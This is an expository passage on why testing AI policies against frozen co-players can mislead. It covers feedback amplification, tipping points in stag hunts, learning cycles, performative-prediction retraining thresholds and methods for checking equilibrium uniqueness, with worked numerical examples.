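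The programme had these effects even though few young job seekers took part. Eligible graduates made up 19 percent of young job seekers on average, and only 35 percent of those offered the programme enrolled, so participants were only about 7 percent of young job seekers even where every eligible graduate received an offer. J-PAL, a research network the researchers belong to, attributes the small overall benefit partly to low enrolment, since people who turned the offer down still faced more competition from those who accepted it.

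The evidence for displacement is weaker than the evidence for the direct benefit. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10 percent level, and men account for most of it. The researchers also couldn't tell whether displacement increased with the share of people who received offers. So few job seekers were eligible that raising the share of eligible people with an offer from 25 to 75 percent raised the share among all job seekers by only 9.5 points. A similar experiment on an AI policy would need to vary the policy's share of the whole market much more widely.

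The experiment also doesn't show that co-players changed their strategies. The job seekers without help may have searched as before and lost out because others reached the same vacancies first. The experiment is therefore evidence that a narrow score can leave out harm, and that using affected people as a baseline can be misleading. A test against fixed co-players could have revealed the same harm if it had recorded everyone's results and included a realistic number of vacancies.

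### Changes small enough to leave expectations alone

Macroeconomists face a similar problem when they use past data to predict the effects of a policy. In the 1970s, Robert Lucas argued that such predictions can fail because people change their behaviour when they come to expect a different kind of policy. *Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) develops a test of whether a policy change is small enough to avoid this problem.

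They divide the effect of a policy change into two parts. The direct effect is what happens if people keep their current rules for forming expectations and making decisions. The expectations-formation effect is the further change that occurs if people conclude that the policy regime has changed. A frozen test leaves out this second effect.

Their test divides the direct effect over a given horizon by its usual standard deviation over that horizon. A result close to 2 or larger means the change is immodest, because people would rarely see anything like it under the current regime. If the result is well below 2, people have little reason to think that the regime has changed.

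Leeper and Zha checked this in a simulated economy where money growth follows one of two regimes, averaging 3 or 13 percent a year. People can't observe the regime, so they infer it from money growth. At the start they are 98 percent sure that growth is in the low regime. The table shows how output changes after four years when the central bank increases the money supply in different ways. Both effects are in standard deviations of the direct effect.

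| Change in policy | Direct effect on output | Effect of changed expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Small increase every month for four years | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| Half as large, every month for four years | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| Twelve times as large, for the first four months only | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| Small monthly increase, but high-growth regimes last one year on average instead of ten | 3.45 | −1.20 |
| Small monthly increase, but the two regimes are more alike | 3.32 | −0.06 |

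With the small monthly increase, people's confidence in the low-growth regime falls from 98 to 4 percent. The resulting change in behaviour cancels the whole direct effect, so a forecast that holds expectations fixed would predict a large rise in output that never happens. The brief increase is the same size in total, but people return to their old beliefs once it ends. A small lasting change can therefore invalidate a forecast more than a large temporary one. This matters for AI deployments because most new policies stay in use.

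The last row is a false alarm, because the direct effect is well above 2 but expectations hardly matter. Missed problems are more serious for an evaluator than false alarms. Leeper and Zha note that the test can miss a problem if people are already unsure which regime they are in. It can also miss short-lived reactions if the horizon is long. During the brief increase, for example, people were almost certain for a few months that the regime had changed, but little of the effect remained four years later.

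An evaluator can compare the planned change with the normal variation in what co-players observe. Suppose the firm's monthly price normally varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.5, independently from month to month. A cut of 1.25 is 2.5 standard deviations, so the rival could notice it in the first month. A lasting cut of 0.25 is harder to detect. The standard deviation of the average price over n months is 0.5/√n, which falls to 0.125 after 16 months. The cut is then 2 standard deviations of that average, so it is modest for horizons well under 16 months but not for longer ones.

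This calculation assumes that co-players learn about the policy only from its effects. If a firm announces that an AI system now sets its prices, a rival may change its strategy before it sees any unusual prices. A modest change can also be important. Leeper and Zha found that many of the changes the US Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest but still affect the economy enough to matter for the Fed's decisions.

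### An estimate before release

Before release, an evaluator can make a rough estimate of how far co-players will move by multiplying three quantities:

expected shift = planned share of interactions × response at full exposure × alignment of the copies

The share is the proportion of the co-players' interactions that the new policy will handle. The response is how far co-players would move if it handled all of them. Alignment is the copies' combined push as a fraction of what it would be if they all pushed the same way. It is 1 when the copies behave identically and 96/300, or about 0.32, for the trading agents with a correlation of 0.1. With many copies whose pushes are equally likely to go either way, alignment is roughly the square root of the correlation. It can be much higher if most copies push in the same direction.

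Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar antitrust calculation of how much of a shopping site's search traffic Google could redirect by changing its rankings. They suppose that 80 percent of the site's search visitors come from Google, and that the site is among the top two results for 70 percent of those visits. Experiments found that ranking a result lower could divert up to 66 percent of the traffic at the first position. They reduce this by a fifth to allow for a smaller effect at the second position. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30 percent, of the traffic. Google would have this power only if many of the site's visitors came through Google and rankings strongly affected their clicks.

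They chose conservative figures because an investigator who wants to establish that a firm has power needs a lower bound. An evaluator who wants to rely on a frozen test should instead use the highest plausible values, and should set alignment to 1 unless there is evidence that the copies' effects cancel.

Suppose a shopping agent will handle 12 percent of purchases in a market. In a sandbox where it handled all purchases, sellers raised their markups by 2 units. If all copies behave alike, the expected rise is 0.12 × 2 × 1 = 0.24 units. Each unit of markup costs the consumer one unit per purchase, so a test against frozen sellers would overstate the agent's benefit by 0.24. If that test showed an advantage of 0.5 over the old agent, the new agent would still be better. The advantage would disappear at a share of 25 percent, which gives the deployer a limit on how widely to release the agent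 without further testing.

Errors in the factors multiply. If the agent's share and the sellers' response were both 50 percent higher than expected, markups would rise by 0.54 and the advantage would be gone. The estimate also assumes that the response is proportional to the share, which the evaluator can check by running the sandbox at several shares. The estimate leaves out feedback among the sellers, so the evaluator should also compare it with what happens during the release.

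An average share can hide large differences between co-players. The agent might account for 12 percent of a seller's orders on average, but 60 percent for one seller in ten and less than 7 percent for the rest. If sellers review their markups only when the agent brings in at least half their orders, a tenth of them will react, though an evaluator who looked only at the average would expect none to. Where reviewing prices takes effort, the evaluator should estimate the share for each seller, starting with those that depend most on the agent.

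## Why it matters that co-players have one stable equilibrium

The estimate of how far a shopping agent would move its sellers left out the sellers' reactions to one another. Because of those reactions, a policy with a small footprint can cause a large shift in co-players' behavior or move them to a different equilibrium.

### How feedback amplifies a small push

Suppose a new shopping agent would lead each seller to raise its markup by 0.1 if the other sellers kept theirs. This is the direct response. Suppose also that each seller matches half of any rise in the average markup, which is a feedback of 0.5. The first rise of 0.1 then causes another of 0.05, then one of 0.025, and so on. If s is the total shift, d the direct response and f the feedback, then s = d + fs, which gives

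total shift = direct response / (1 − feedback)

With a direct response of 0.1 and a feedback of 0.5, the total shift is 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. With a feedback of 0.9, the same direct response leads to a total shift of 1.0. High feedback also makes the result very sensitive to errors in the feedback estimate. If the true feedback is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the shift doubles to 2.0, whereas a feedback of 0.55 instead of 0.5 only raises it from 0.20 to 0.22.

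The formula applies near a regular equilibrium, which moves only slightly when conditions change slightly. As feedback approaches 1, the same change in conditions moves the equilibrium further. Above 1, each reaction is larger than the one before, so the co-players move away from the equilibrium and the formula no longer describes where they go.

Feedback can also be negative. If sellers offset half of any change in the average, the shift is 0.1/1.5, or 0.067. But strong negative feedback can prevent co-players from settling. In Nekoei and colleagues' example of three agents choosing weights, the direct response is 2 and the feedback is −4/3. The formula correctly gives 0.86, but the agents reach that value only if they take turns.

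Positive feedback also makes co-players settle more slowly. In the table, each seller is assumed to adapt with a time constant of one month if the others did not change.

| Feedback | Eventual shift | Time constant of the group | Shift after 1 month | Shift after 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 month | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 months | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 10 months | 0.10 | 0.63 |

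After one month, the three groups have moved by similar amounts, although their eventual shifts differ by a factor of ten. An evaluator can therefore largely ignore feedback over a few weeks, but over a year it may matter more than the direct response.

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) found such feedback among language-model agents. Ten copies of a small model played six games, and the researchers varied which copies could see one another's past actions. In every game, the actions an agent had observed helped predict how it changed its own. Agents imitated the others in five games and avoided their choices in the sixth, where a venue was enjoyable only if it wasn't crowded.

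In Ilami and Heydari's simplified model, each agent moves partly towards a target set by the game and partly towards the average of the agents it observes. Suppose the average pulls nine times as strongly as the target. If the target changes and only one agent can adapt, that agent moves a tenth of the way to the new target, because the others stay where they were. If all the agents can adapt, they eventually move the whole way. A test with one adapting co-player among frozen ones would therefore understate the shift by a factor of ten.

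### A stag hunt with a tipping point

When co-players have several stable equilibria, a slightly larger push can lead to a very different outcome. In a stag hunt, agents meet in random pairs and each chooses to hunt stag or hare. Hunting stag together gives each a payoff of 10, hunting stag alone gives 0, and hunting hare always gives 6. If a share x of the population hunts stag, the average payoff from hunting stag is 10x, so stag is the better choice when x is above 60 percent. Everyone hunting stag and everyone hunting hare are stable equilibria, and 60 percent is the tipping point between them.

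Suppose 62 percent of the co-players currently hunt stag, and a deployer adds a fleet of agents that always hunt hare.

| Fleet's share of the population | Stag hunters at release | Co-players end up hunting | Co-players' eventual payoff | Fleet's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.0% | stag | 10 | – |
| 3% | 60.1% | stag | 9.7 | 6 |
| 5% | 58.9% | hare | 6 | 6 |

The fleet earns 6 whatever the co-players do, so a frozen test predicts the fleet's score exactly but does not reveal the collapse. Recording the co-players' payoffs in the frozen test would help only a little, because a stag hunter would earn 6.01 with the smaller fleet and 5.89 with the larger one. That difference of 0.12 eventually grows to 3.7.

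The frozen test also understates how much the choice of policy matters. A fleet that always hunted stag and made up 5 percent of the population would score 6.39 in the test, against 6 for the hare fleet, but it would earn 10 after the co-players had adapted.

Even the good outcome at 3 percent is fragile. A population of 1,000 would have about 601 stag hunters, and the tipping point is 600, so a couple of agents randomly switching to hare could lead the whole group to end up hunting hare.

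The fleet's maximum safe size also depends on when it is released. If the deployer waited until 80 percent of the co-players hunted stag, the fleet could make up almost 25 percent of the population without tipping them away from stag. Once they all hunted stag, the limit would be 40 percent. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, derive this last limit for stag hunts in general. If the share of agents that never hunt stag exceeds 1 minus the tipping point, the stag equilibrium disappears, wherever the others start. Below that limit, the outcome depends on how many of the others hunt stag at the start.

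Removing the fleet after a collapse would not restore stag hunting, because once everyone has stopped, nobody gains by being the first to resume. Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of danger equilibrium selection risk. They argue that the timing and scale of a deployment can determine which equilibrium a society ends up in, and that leaving a bad one may be difficult or impossible.

A fleet below the limit can still make a stable equilibrium less durable. In Huang and colleagues' model, agents sometimes switch at random, and enough switches can carry the group over the tipping point. The expected wait before this happens grows exponentially with the height of a barrier, which in this stag hunt is proportional to the square of the distance to the tipping point. If everyone hunts stag, that distance is 40 percentage points. If a fleet making up 20 percent of the group hunts hare instead,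 the distance halves and the barrier falls to a quarter, which reduces the wait to about its fourth root. A collapse that would have taken 10,000 months on average would then take about 10 months.

### How large a tipping minority has to be

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) measured tipping points in simulated populations of 10,000 agents. The agents met in pairs, earned points for using the same word, and chose their words by rules that researchers had extracted from four language models. Once a population had settled on one of two words, committed agents that always used the other word replaced some of its members. The tipping point was the smallest share of committed agents that converted the population in at least half of the runs.

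In the network with the most uneven connections, the median tipping point was 16 percent when the committed agents were placed at random, 3 percent when they held the best-connected positions and 35 percent when they held the least-connected ones. A fleet's share of the population can therefore be a poor guide to its influence. Testing the fleet among co-players who all meet one another can also mislead. With one model, the median share needed to overturn the population's preferred word was 29 percent when everyone could meet and 13 percent when each agent had only four contacts. Another model showed the opposite pattern.

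The results also varied widely between words. Some conventions collapsed without any committed agents, while others survived until at least 95 percent of the population had committed to the alternative. The word game is much simpler than a real deployment, so the exact percentages probably won't apply there. But the range is wide enough that an evaluator shouldn't assume a standard safe share of committed agents, such as the 25 percent that Passaro and colleagues cite from experiments with people.

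A trial with a small fleet may not reveal a tipping point. Huang and colleagues simulated hunters on a grid and added agents committed to hunting stag. When catching a stag took seven or more hunters, the committed agents made a difference only if there were enough of them.

A game's payoffs also don't determine which equilibrium a particular group will reach. In Ilami and Heydari's stag hunt, the language models coordinated on stag almost regardless of how much they could see of one another, even though the hunt succeeded only if everyone joined. In the stag hunt from *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), pairs of AI learners ended up hunting hare in every setting, while most other pairings settled on stag.

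### A single equilibrium that co-players may never reach

If a game has only one equilibrium, the co-players can't settle at a different one, but they may not settle at that one either. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses a point to the second if they differ. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (2020) gives this as an example of a game whose only equilibrium is fully mixed, meaning that each player chooses at random among all their actions. In this equilibrium, both players show heads half the time.

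Away from the equilibrium, one player always has a reason to change, and that change gives the other a reason to change too. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves that players in games of this kind never settle if they use any of a broad family of learning rules, which favour actions that have done well so far while avoiding abrupt changes. The players keep returning close to where they started.

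Suppose one co-player's share of heads swings between 20 and 80 percent. A policy that bets on heads would gain 0.6 points per round if the co-player were frozen at the top of the swing and lose 0.6 if it were frozen at the bottom. The test result would therefore depend mainly on when the evaluator froze the co-player, even though the policy would break even over a whole cycle.

Over a long horizon, the equilibrium may still predict average payoffs. In fictitious play, a simple learning rule, each player chooses the best response to how often the other has played each action so far. As *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts, Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that average payoffs under this rule converge to their equilibrium values in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss.

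Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that this reassurance doesn't extend to all games. In his numerical example, two players each pick 1, 2 or 3. The first player earns a point if the numbers match. The second earns a point if its number is one lower than the first player's, with 3 counting as one lower than 1. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random and earn an average of a third of a point per round.

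If both begin with 1 and use fictitious play, the second player eventually switches to 3, because 3 wins against 1. The first player then follows to 3, the second moves to 2, the first follows, the second moves to 1, and the first follows, completing a six-step cycle. Each step eventually lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before, because new moves have a longer history to outweigh. A full cycle therefore takes almost ten times as long as the previous one.

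This is a problem for an evaluator who waits for co-players to stop changing, because they may repeat the same actions for 1,000 rounds, then switch and repeat the new ones for about 1,470. The equilibrium also gives the wrong prediction of payoffs. Exactly one player earns a point at every step of the cycle, so together they earn 1 per round, compared with two thirds at the equilibrium.

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, show that the problem isn't limited to fictitious play. A cycle is stable under a continuous version of that rule exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic, which makes actions more common if they earn more than average. They also show that the two games differ because of the length of their cycles. Play that follows a stable four-step cycle, like the one in matching pennies, averages out to the equilibrium,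 but play that follows a longer cycle in a two-player game with a fully mixed equilibrium does not.

Even in Shapley's game, whether play reaches the equilibrium may depend on where it starts. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, reports that in a representative game, fictitious play from random starting strategies reached the equilibrium about a third of the time. This is hard to reconcile with Biggar and Papadimitriou's account that play starting near the equilibrium spirals away from it. Even if Ganzfried's result holds, a one-in-three chance of reaching the equilibrium would be a weak basis for trusting a test.

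A different learning rule can sometimes stop the cycling. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) shows that players can reach some mixed equilibria if they respond smoothly to differences in payoff and adjust in small enough steps. Convergence is slow. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so reducing it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

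### Unique, locally stable and globally attracting

An equilibrium is unique if the game has no other. Stability, as used so far, is local because it concerns only small disturbances. An equilibrium is globally attracting if co-players reach it from every starting point. Uniqueness depends only on the game, but the other two properties also depend on how the co-players learn. The table shows which of the three properties hold in each example so far, under the learning rules described for it.

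| Example | Unique | Locally stable | Globally attracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing problem, both prices at 3.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stag hunt, everyone hunts stag | No | Yes | No |
| Matching pennies, both play at random | Yes | No, players keep circling | No |
| Shapley's game, both play at random | Yes | No, players move away | No |

A globally attracting equilibrium must be unique, since co-players who started at another equilibrium would stay there. But a unique equilibrium may not be globally attracting, even if it is locally stable, because co-players who start far away could cycle around it indefinitely.

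According to So and Ma, earlier work has shown for several classes of learning rules that an equilibrium is locally stable in this sense exactly when it is strict, meaning that each player has a single best action. Both equilibria of the stag hunt are strict, and so is mutual betrayal, the only equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A strict equilibrium suits frozen tests because a small enough change in payoffs leaves everyone's best action the same. For example, if a population had already settled on stag, a fleet that played hare and made up 5 percent of it wouldn't change anyone else's choice.

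A test against fixed co-players can work even if they wouldn't converge to the same equilibrium from every starting point, as long as they start well inside the basin of attraction of a nearby stable equilibrium and the new policy leaves them there. With global attraction, the evaluator doesn't have to locate the edge of the basin, which is often hard to find, but still has to estimate how far the co-players will shift in total.

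### The retraining threshold

When a deployer retrains its model on data that the previous version influenced, the model itself becomes part of the feedback. Perdomo and colleagues give a condition under which this process settles. It uses the sensitivity ε, which limits how far the data move per unit of change in the model, and two properties of the loss. Strong convexity, γ, is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Smoothness, β, is an upper limit on how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model changes by one unit. Retraining converges to a unique stable point, where retraining again would return the same model, if

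ε < γ/β

If the model changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss has a curvature of at least γ, the best model for the new data moves by at most εβ/γ. Each round of retraining therefore changes the model by at most ρ = εβ/γ times as much as the round before. If ρ is below 1, the changes shrink, and the stable point is no further from the original model than the size of the first change divided by 1 − ρ.

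Convergence can still take a long time. If each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by exactly ρ, reducing that distance by a factor of 100 takes 7 rounds when ρ is 0.5, 44 when it is 0.9 and 459 when it is 0.99.

The stable point also may not be the best model. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model predicts coin flips and its predictions influence the coin. Suppose the best coefficient would be 0.1 without that influence, and each unit of the coefficient moves the coin's bias by 0.3. Retraining settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.14, but the coefficient with the lowest loss after deployment is 0.1/(1 − 0.6), or 0.25. Retraining settles below the best value because each round treats the latest data as fixed, as a frozen test does.

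At or above the threshold, retraining can fail to converge. In the example where the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, no model is stable, and retraining alternates forever between predicting 1 and predicting 0.

### What the hardness result means for a given system

Finding a stable point where plain retraining fails is hard in general, even for more sophisticated methods. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (January 2026), Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues proved that finding even an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete when ρ is just above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient general method. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, including finding an equilibrium of an arbitrary game.

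The hard cases that Anagnostides and colleagues construct look simple, with a squared-distance loss and data that shift linearly with the model. For an accuracy of 0.001 on their measure, ρ is at most about 1.07 in these cases. They also prove that any method that learns about the system only by retraining may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of model parameters. That result doesn't depend on unproved assumptions about PPAD.

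So if ρ is above 1, an evaluator needs evidence from the system itself before claiming that a standard algorithm will find the stable point, or that a deployer who keeps retraining will reach it in a reasonable time. A deployer could try to lower ρ by adding a penalty that increases the curvature of the loss, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a strong penalty can remove the equilibria that made the model useful.

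The result concerns worst cases, so it is much less informative about any particular system. A system with a ρ of 1.5 may still have one stable point that retraining reaches within a few rounds. The constants ε, β and γ are also worst-case limits, so the actual feedback can be well below ρ. With a single parameter, an evaluator could find a stable point by trying values across the range. With two parameters, the hardness appears when the required accuracy is far finer than a noisy deployment would justify.

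Many deployments also have more structure than the hard cases. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that stable points may be easier to find in ordinary strategic classification, where people alter their features to get a better decision from a published model, but they leave the question open. If the deployer keeps its policy fixed, the evaluator only needs to know how co-players respond to that policy. This is simple when they respond independently, but when they also react to one another, finding their equilibrium can still be PPAD-complete.

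A deployer can avoid the difficulty by choosing at random among several models. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* proves that a uniform mixture of the models produced by any no-regret algorithm is approximately stable, no matter how the population responds. A no-regret algorithm's average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. In the alternating example, the deployer could predict slightly less than one half half the time and slightly more the rest of the time. The outcomes would be 1 and 0 equally often, and no single prediction would have a noticeably lower average loss on those data.

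This kind of stability gives the deployer no reason to abandon the mixture, but the outcomes still jump between 0 and 1. An evaluator who tested the mixture only on data from the lower prediction would see all 1s, so the test has to include data from every model in the mixture, weighted by how often the deployer will use it.

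## Checking for a single stable equilibrium

If co-players will move noticeably before the horizon, the evaluator needs to know where they will settle and whether they could settle anywhere else. The strongest evidence comes from the payoffs, which the evaluator can sometimes use to prove that there is only one equilibrium. When the payoffs are unknown, the evaluator can measure how co-players respond to one another, run simulations from many starting points, or raise and lower the policy's use in a sandbox. These methods can reveal a second equilibrium but can't rule one out.

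Every check should include the new policy, because it may have moved or removed the earlier equilibrium. A policy that stays fixed after release is part of the co-players' environment, while one that keeps learning counts as another agent.

### Payoffs that allow only one equilibrium

In 1965, J. B. Rosen found a condition under which a game has exactly one equilibrium. Leon, Sakos and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies*, restate it for agents that choose numbers, such as prices. Let x be the list of all agents' actions, and let v(x) list how much each agent's payoff would rise per unit increase in its own action. The equilibrium is unique if each agent has diminishing returns to its own action, the actions have a closed and bounded range, and any two different lists x and x′ satisfy

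(v(x) − v(x′)) · (x − x′) < 0

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. When the agents move from x′ to x, their incentives must change, on balance, in the direction opposite to the move. At an equilibrium inside the allowed range, every entry of v is zero, because no agent gains from a small change. There can't be two such equilibria, because they would make the left side zero and violate the condition.

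A game is strongly monotone if the left side is always at most −μ‖x − x′‖² for some positive μ. In such a game, a new policy that changes the incentives v by at most d moves the equilibrium by at most d/μ.

In the pricing problem, with both firms adjusting their prices, the incentives are 10 − 4p + r and 10 − 4r + p. Their rates of change form a matrix with rows (−4, 1) and (1, −4), whose eigenvalues are −3 and −5. Both are negative, so the game is strongly monotone with μ = 3, and prices of 3.33 are the only equilibrium. A change of 0.3 in one firm's incentive could move the prices by at most 0.1, and the actual shift would be 0.08. (If the matrix isn't symmetric, the evaluator should first average it with its mirror image across the diagonal.)

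One eigenvalue calculation is enough here because profits are quadratic, which makes the matrix the same at every price. With more complicated payoffs, the matrix varies, and the condition has to hold everywhere. Leon and colleagues prove that checking this is NP-hard once a payoff contains cubes or higher powers of the agent's own action, so no known method is fast in every case. They propose having a computer search for a proof that uses sums of squares, which can never be negative. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² is never negative because it equals (x − y)² + y². Almost every monotone game has a proof of this kind at some finite size. But a search that finds nothing doesn't settle whether the game is monotone, and larger searches quickly require much more computation.

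Supermodular games allow a simpler check. In these games, each agent gains more from raising its action when the others raise theirs, as often happens when sellers compete on price. There is a highest and a lowest equilibrium, and any others lie between them, so if these two are the same, there is only one equilibrium. To find the highest, the evaluator starts every agent at its maximum action and lets them all best-respond repeatedly. Starting from the minimum leads to the lowest. Su and Xu (2026), in *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium*, credit Van Zandt and Vives with a version for agents that have private information. The table applies the method to the pricing problem, where the best response to a price r is (10 + r)/4.

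| Round | Both firms start at 5 | Both firms start at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 3.75 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 3.13 |
| 3 | 3.36 | 3.28 |
| 4 | 3.34 | 3.32 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The two runs meet, so this range contains no other equilibrium. In the stag hunt, which has two stable equilibria, the runs would never meet. Even when the runs stay apart, the gap between them may be small enough to ignore. If sellers' markups were 1.3 in the highest equilibrium and 1.1 in the lowest, and each unit of markup cost the consumer one unit, not knowing which equilibrium the sellers would reach could add at most 0.2 to the error.

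A game can fail these tests without having several equilibria. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports that learning algorithms converge in first-price auctions, even though these auctions don't satisfy monotonicity even in simple cases. A pass is only as reliable as the payoffs the evaluator wrote down. A seller that never revises its pricing rule, or that cares about market share, may not behave as its profit function predicts.

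### Nudging each co-player

An evaluator who doesn't know the payoffs can measure how co-players respond to each other. In a sandbox, the evaluator holds one co-player's behaviour slightly above its usual level and lets another adapt while the rest stay frozen. If agent j is held and agent i adapts, the change in i's behaviour divided by the change in j's is the entry in row i, column j of a matrix M. The diagonal of M is zero.

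The spectral radius of M, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks in each round of replies. With two agents, it is the square root of the product of their responses, ignoring any minus sign. If agent 1 moves 0.4 units for each unit agent 2 moves, and agent 2 moves 0.9 units for each unit agent 1 moves, the radius is √0.36, or 0.6.

The same matrix predicts where a push will end. If the new policy directly pushes agent 1 by 0.1, the final shifts satisfy

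s₁ = 0.1 + 0.4s₂

s₂ = 0.9s₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives s₁ = 0.1/(1 − 0.36) = 0.156, so s₂ = 0.141. Agent 2 moves almost as far as agent 1, although the policy never affected it directly.

The table compares this pair with two others. Agents that reply in full switch to their best response every round, while gradual adjusters move a small part of the way toward it.

| Agent 1's response | Agent 2's response | Spectral radius | Full replies | Gradual adjustment | Final shifts after a push of 0.1 |
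|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.60 | Settle | Settles | 0.156 and 0.141 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.10 | Diverge | Diverges | None |
| −0.8 | 1.5 | 1.10 | Diverge | Settles | 0.045 and 0.068, if gradual |

With responses of 0.8 and 1.5, a disturbance that starts with one agent comes back to it 20 percent larger, so the equilibrium is unstable. Slower adjustment delays the agents' move away from equilibrium but doesn't prevent it. If both agents have the same time constant, the disturbance doubles about every seven time constants, and a short test could easily miss this growth. The equations for the final shifts still have a solution, −0.5 and −0.75, but the agents don't converge to it, as is the case whenever feedback is above 1.

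With responses of −0.8 and 1.5, a disturbance of 0.1 comes back as −0.12 and then as 0.144, so agents that move all the way to their best response overshoot by more each time. Agents that cover less than about 91 percent of the distance to their best response in each round settle at the equilibrium. At 50 percent, each round shrinks the disturbance by about a quarter. Whether this equilibrium is stable therefore depends on how quickly the agents adjust as well as on their responses.

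Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, show that for two gradual learners, influences of opposite sign help stability and influences of the same sign hurt it. They also show that if each agent chooses a single number and is at the peak of its own payoff, a stable equilibrium stays stable whichever agent learns faster. This result doesn't hold in general when each agent chooses several numbers, but in a second paper with the same main title, Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020) confirm that it does hold for games with exactly opposed interests.

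Adding a third agent can also make relative speed matter. For example, three agents might form a ring in which each responds only to the one before it, with responses of 2.5, 2.5 and −2.5. If they adjust gradually at equal speeds, they spiral away from equilibrium. If one adjusts ten times as fast as the others, all three settle. An evaluator should therefore combine the measured M with the measured time constants.

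In large groups, responses too small to measure individually can add up. If each of 101 sellers moves by 0.009 for each unit that any other seller moves, the radius is 100 × 0.009 = 0.9, and a push on all of them ends up ten times as large. Nudging one seller would barely move any of the others. Nudging 100 sellers together by one unit would move the last one by 0.9, which measures the radius directly.

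### Why small nudges can't rule out a second equilibrium

In a stag hunt where everyone in a large population hunts stag, nudging one hunter changes nobody else's choice. Every entry of M is therefore zero, the best possible result, even though everyone hunting hare is also a stable equilibrium. M describes only the area around the tested state.

Su and Xu give a condition that does guarantee uniqueness. Their matrix also compares agents' influence on each other with their sensitivity to their own actions, but it uses worst cases over the entire range of behaviour. Each entry is the largest effect that one agent's action can have on another's incentive, divided by the smallest effect that the other agent's own action can have on that incentive. If the spectral radius of this matrix is below 1, there is exactly one equilibrium. If there were two, the distance between them, measured agent by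 agent, could be no larger than that distance multiplied by the matrix, and applying this bound repeatedly would shrink the distance to zero.

The radius condition ignores signs, so the pair with responses of −0.8 and 1.5 fails it. That pair still has a single equilibrium if the responses are the same everywhere, and Rosen's condition can confirm this. When incentives are scaled so that each agent's own effect is −1, the averaged matrix has rows (−1, 0.35) and (0.35, −1), and both eigenvalues are negative. Responses of 0.1 and 3 pass the radius condition, with a radius of 0.55, but fail Rosen's at this scaling because the averaged matrix has a positive eigenvalue. Multiplying agent 1's payoffs by 30, which changes none of its choices, makes both eigenvalues negative. It is worth trying both conditions, and rescaling the payoffs, before doubting that the equilibrium is unique.

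With outside co-players, an evaluator can approximate the worst case by repeating the nudges from different states and with different sizes. If the radius stays well below 1 even with the largest response measured, a second equilibrium is less likely. But the evaluator can still miss a jump between two measured states, such as a seller abandoning a market below a certain price.

### Fitting a game that has one equilibrium by design

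An evaluator may want to use the best responses recorded from the nudges to fit a model of the whole game. *Learning Parametric Monotone Games* (Bemporad and Tatarenko, 2026) gives a method for doing this from samples of the agents' costs or best responses. The method requires the fitted game, or surrogate, to be monotone.

They enforce monotonicity in two ways. The first adds a penalty during fitting whenever the surrogate breaks the condition at a sampled point, which encourages monotonicity but doesn't guarantee it. The second builds monotonicity into the surrogate by combining a convex cost function shared by all agents with equal and opposite influences between pairs of agents. A strongly monotone surrogate has exactly one equilibrium.

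Because the real game may not be monotone, Bemporad and Tatarenko suggest checking the prediction afterwards by having each real agent give its best response to the surrogate's equilibrium. If these responses are all close to the predicted actions, the prediction is approximately an equilibrium of the real game. In one test, two agents played a non-monotone game in which each chose two numbers between −2 and 2. After the surrogate was trained on 2,000 samples, the average distance between the predicted equilibria and the agents' real best responses was about 0.00001.

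This is an impressive prediction, but it is not evidence that the equilibrium is unique. The surrogate has one equilibrium because the researchers required it to, and the check covers only that point. Suppose two sellers each respond to the other's markup r with a markup of 1 + 0.2(r − 1) when r is below 3, and 5 + 0.2(r − 5) otherwise. They have stable equilibria at 1 and 5. If all the samples have r below 2, a straight line fits them perfectly, predicts a single equilibrium at 1 and passes the check with no error.

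The surrogate also doesn't reliably measure how monotone the real game is. In another test, Bemporad and Tatarenko asked for a μ of at least 0.2, although the game's formula implies a true value of about 0.15 over the range they sampled. Four versions of the method gave surrogates with values of 0.02, 0.09, 0.27 and 0.49. The two with the lowest values predicted the equilibrium about ten times as accurately as the two that looked safer.

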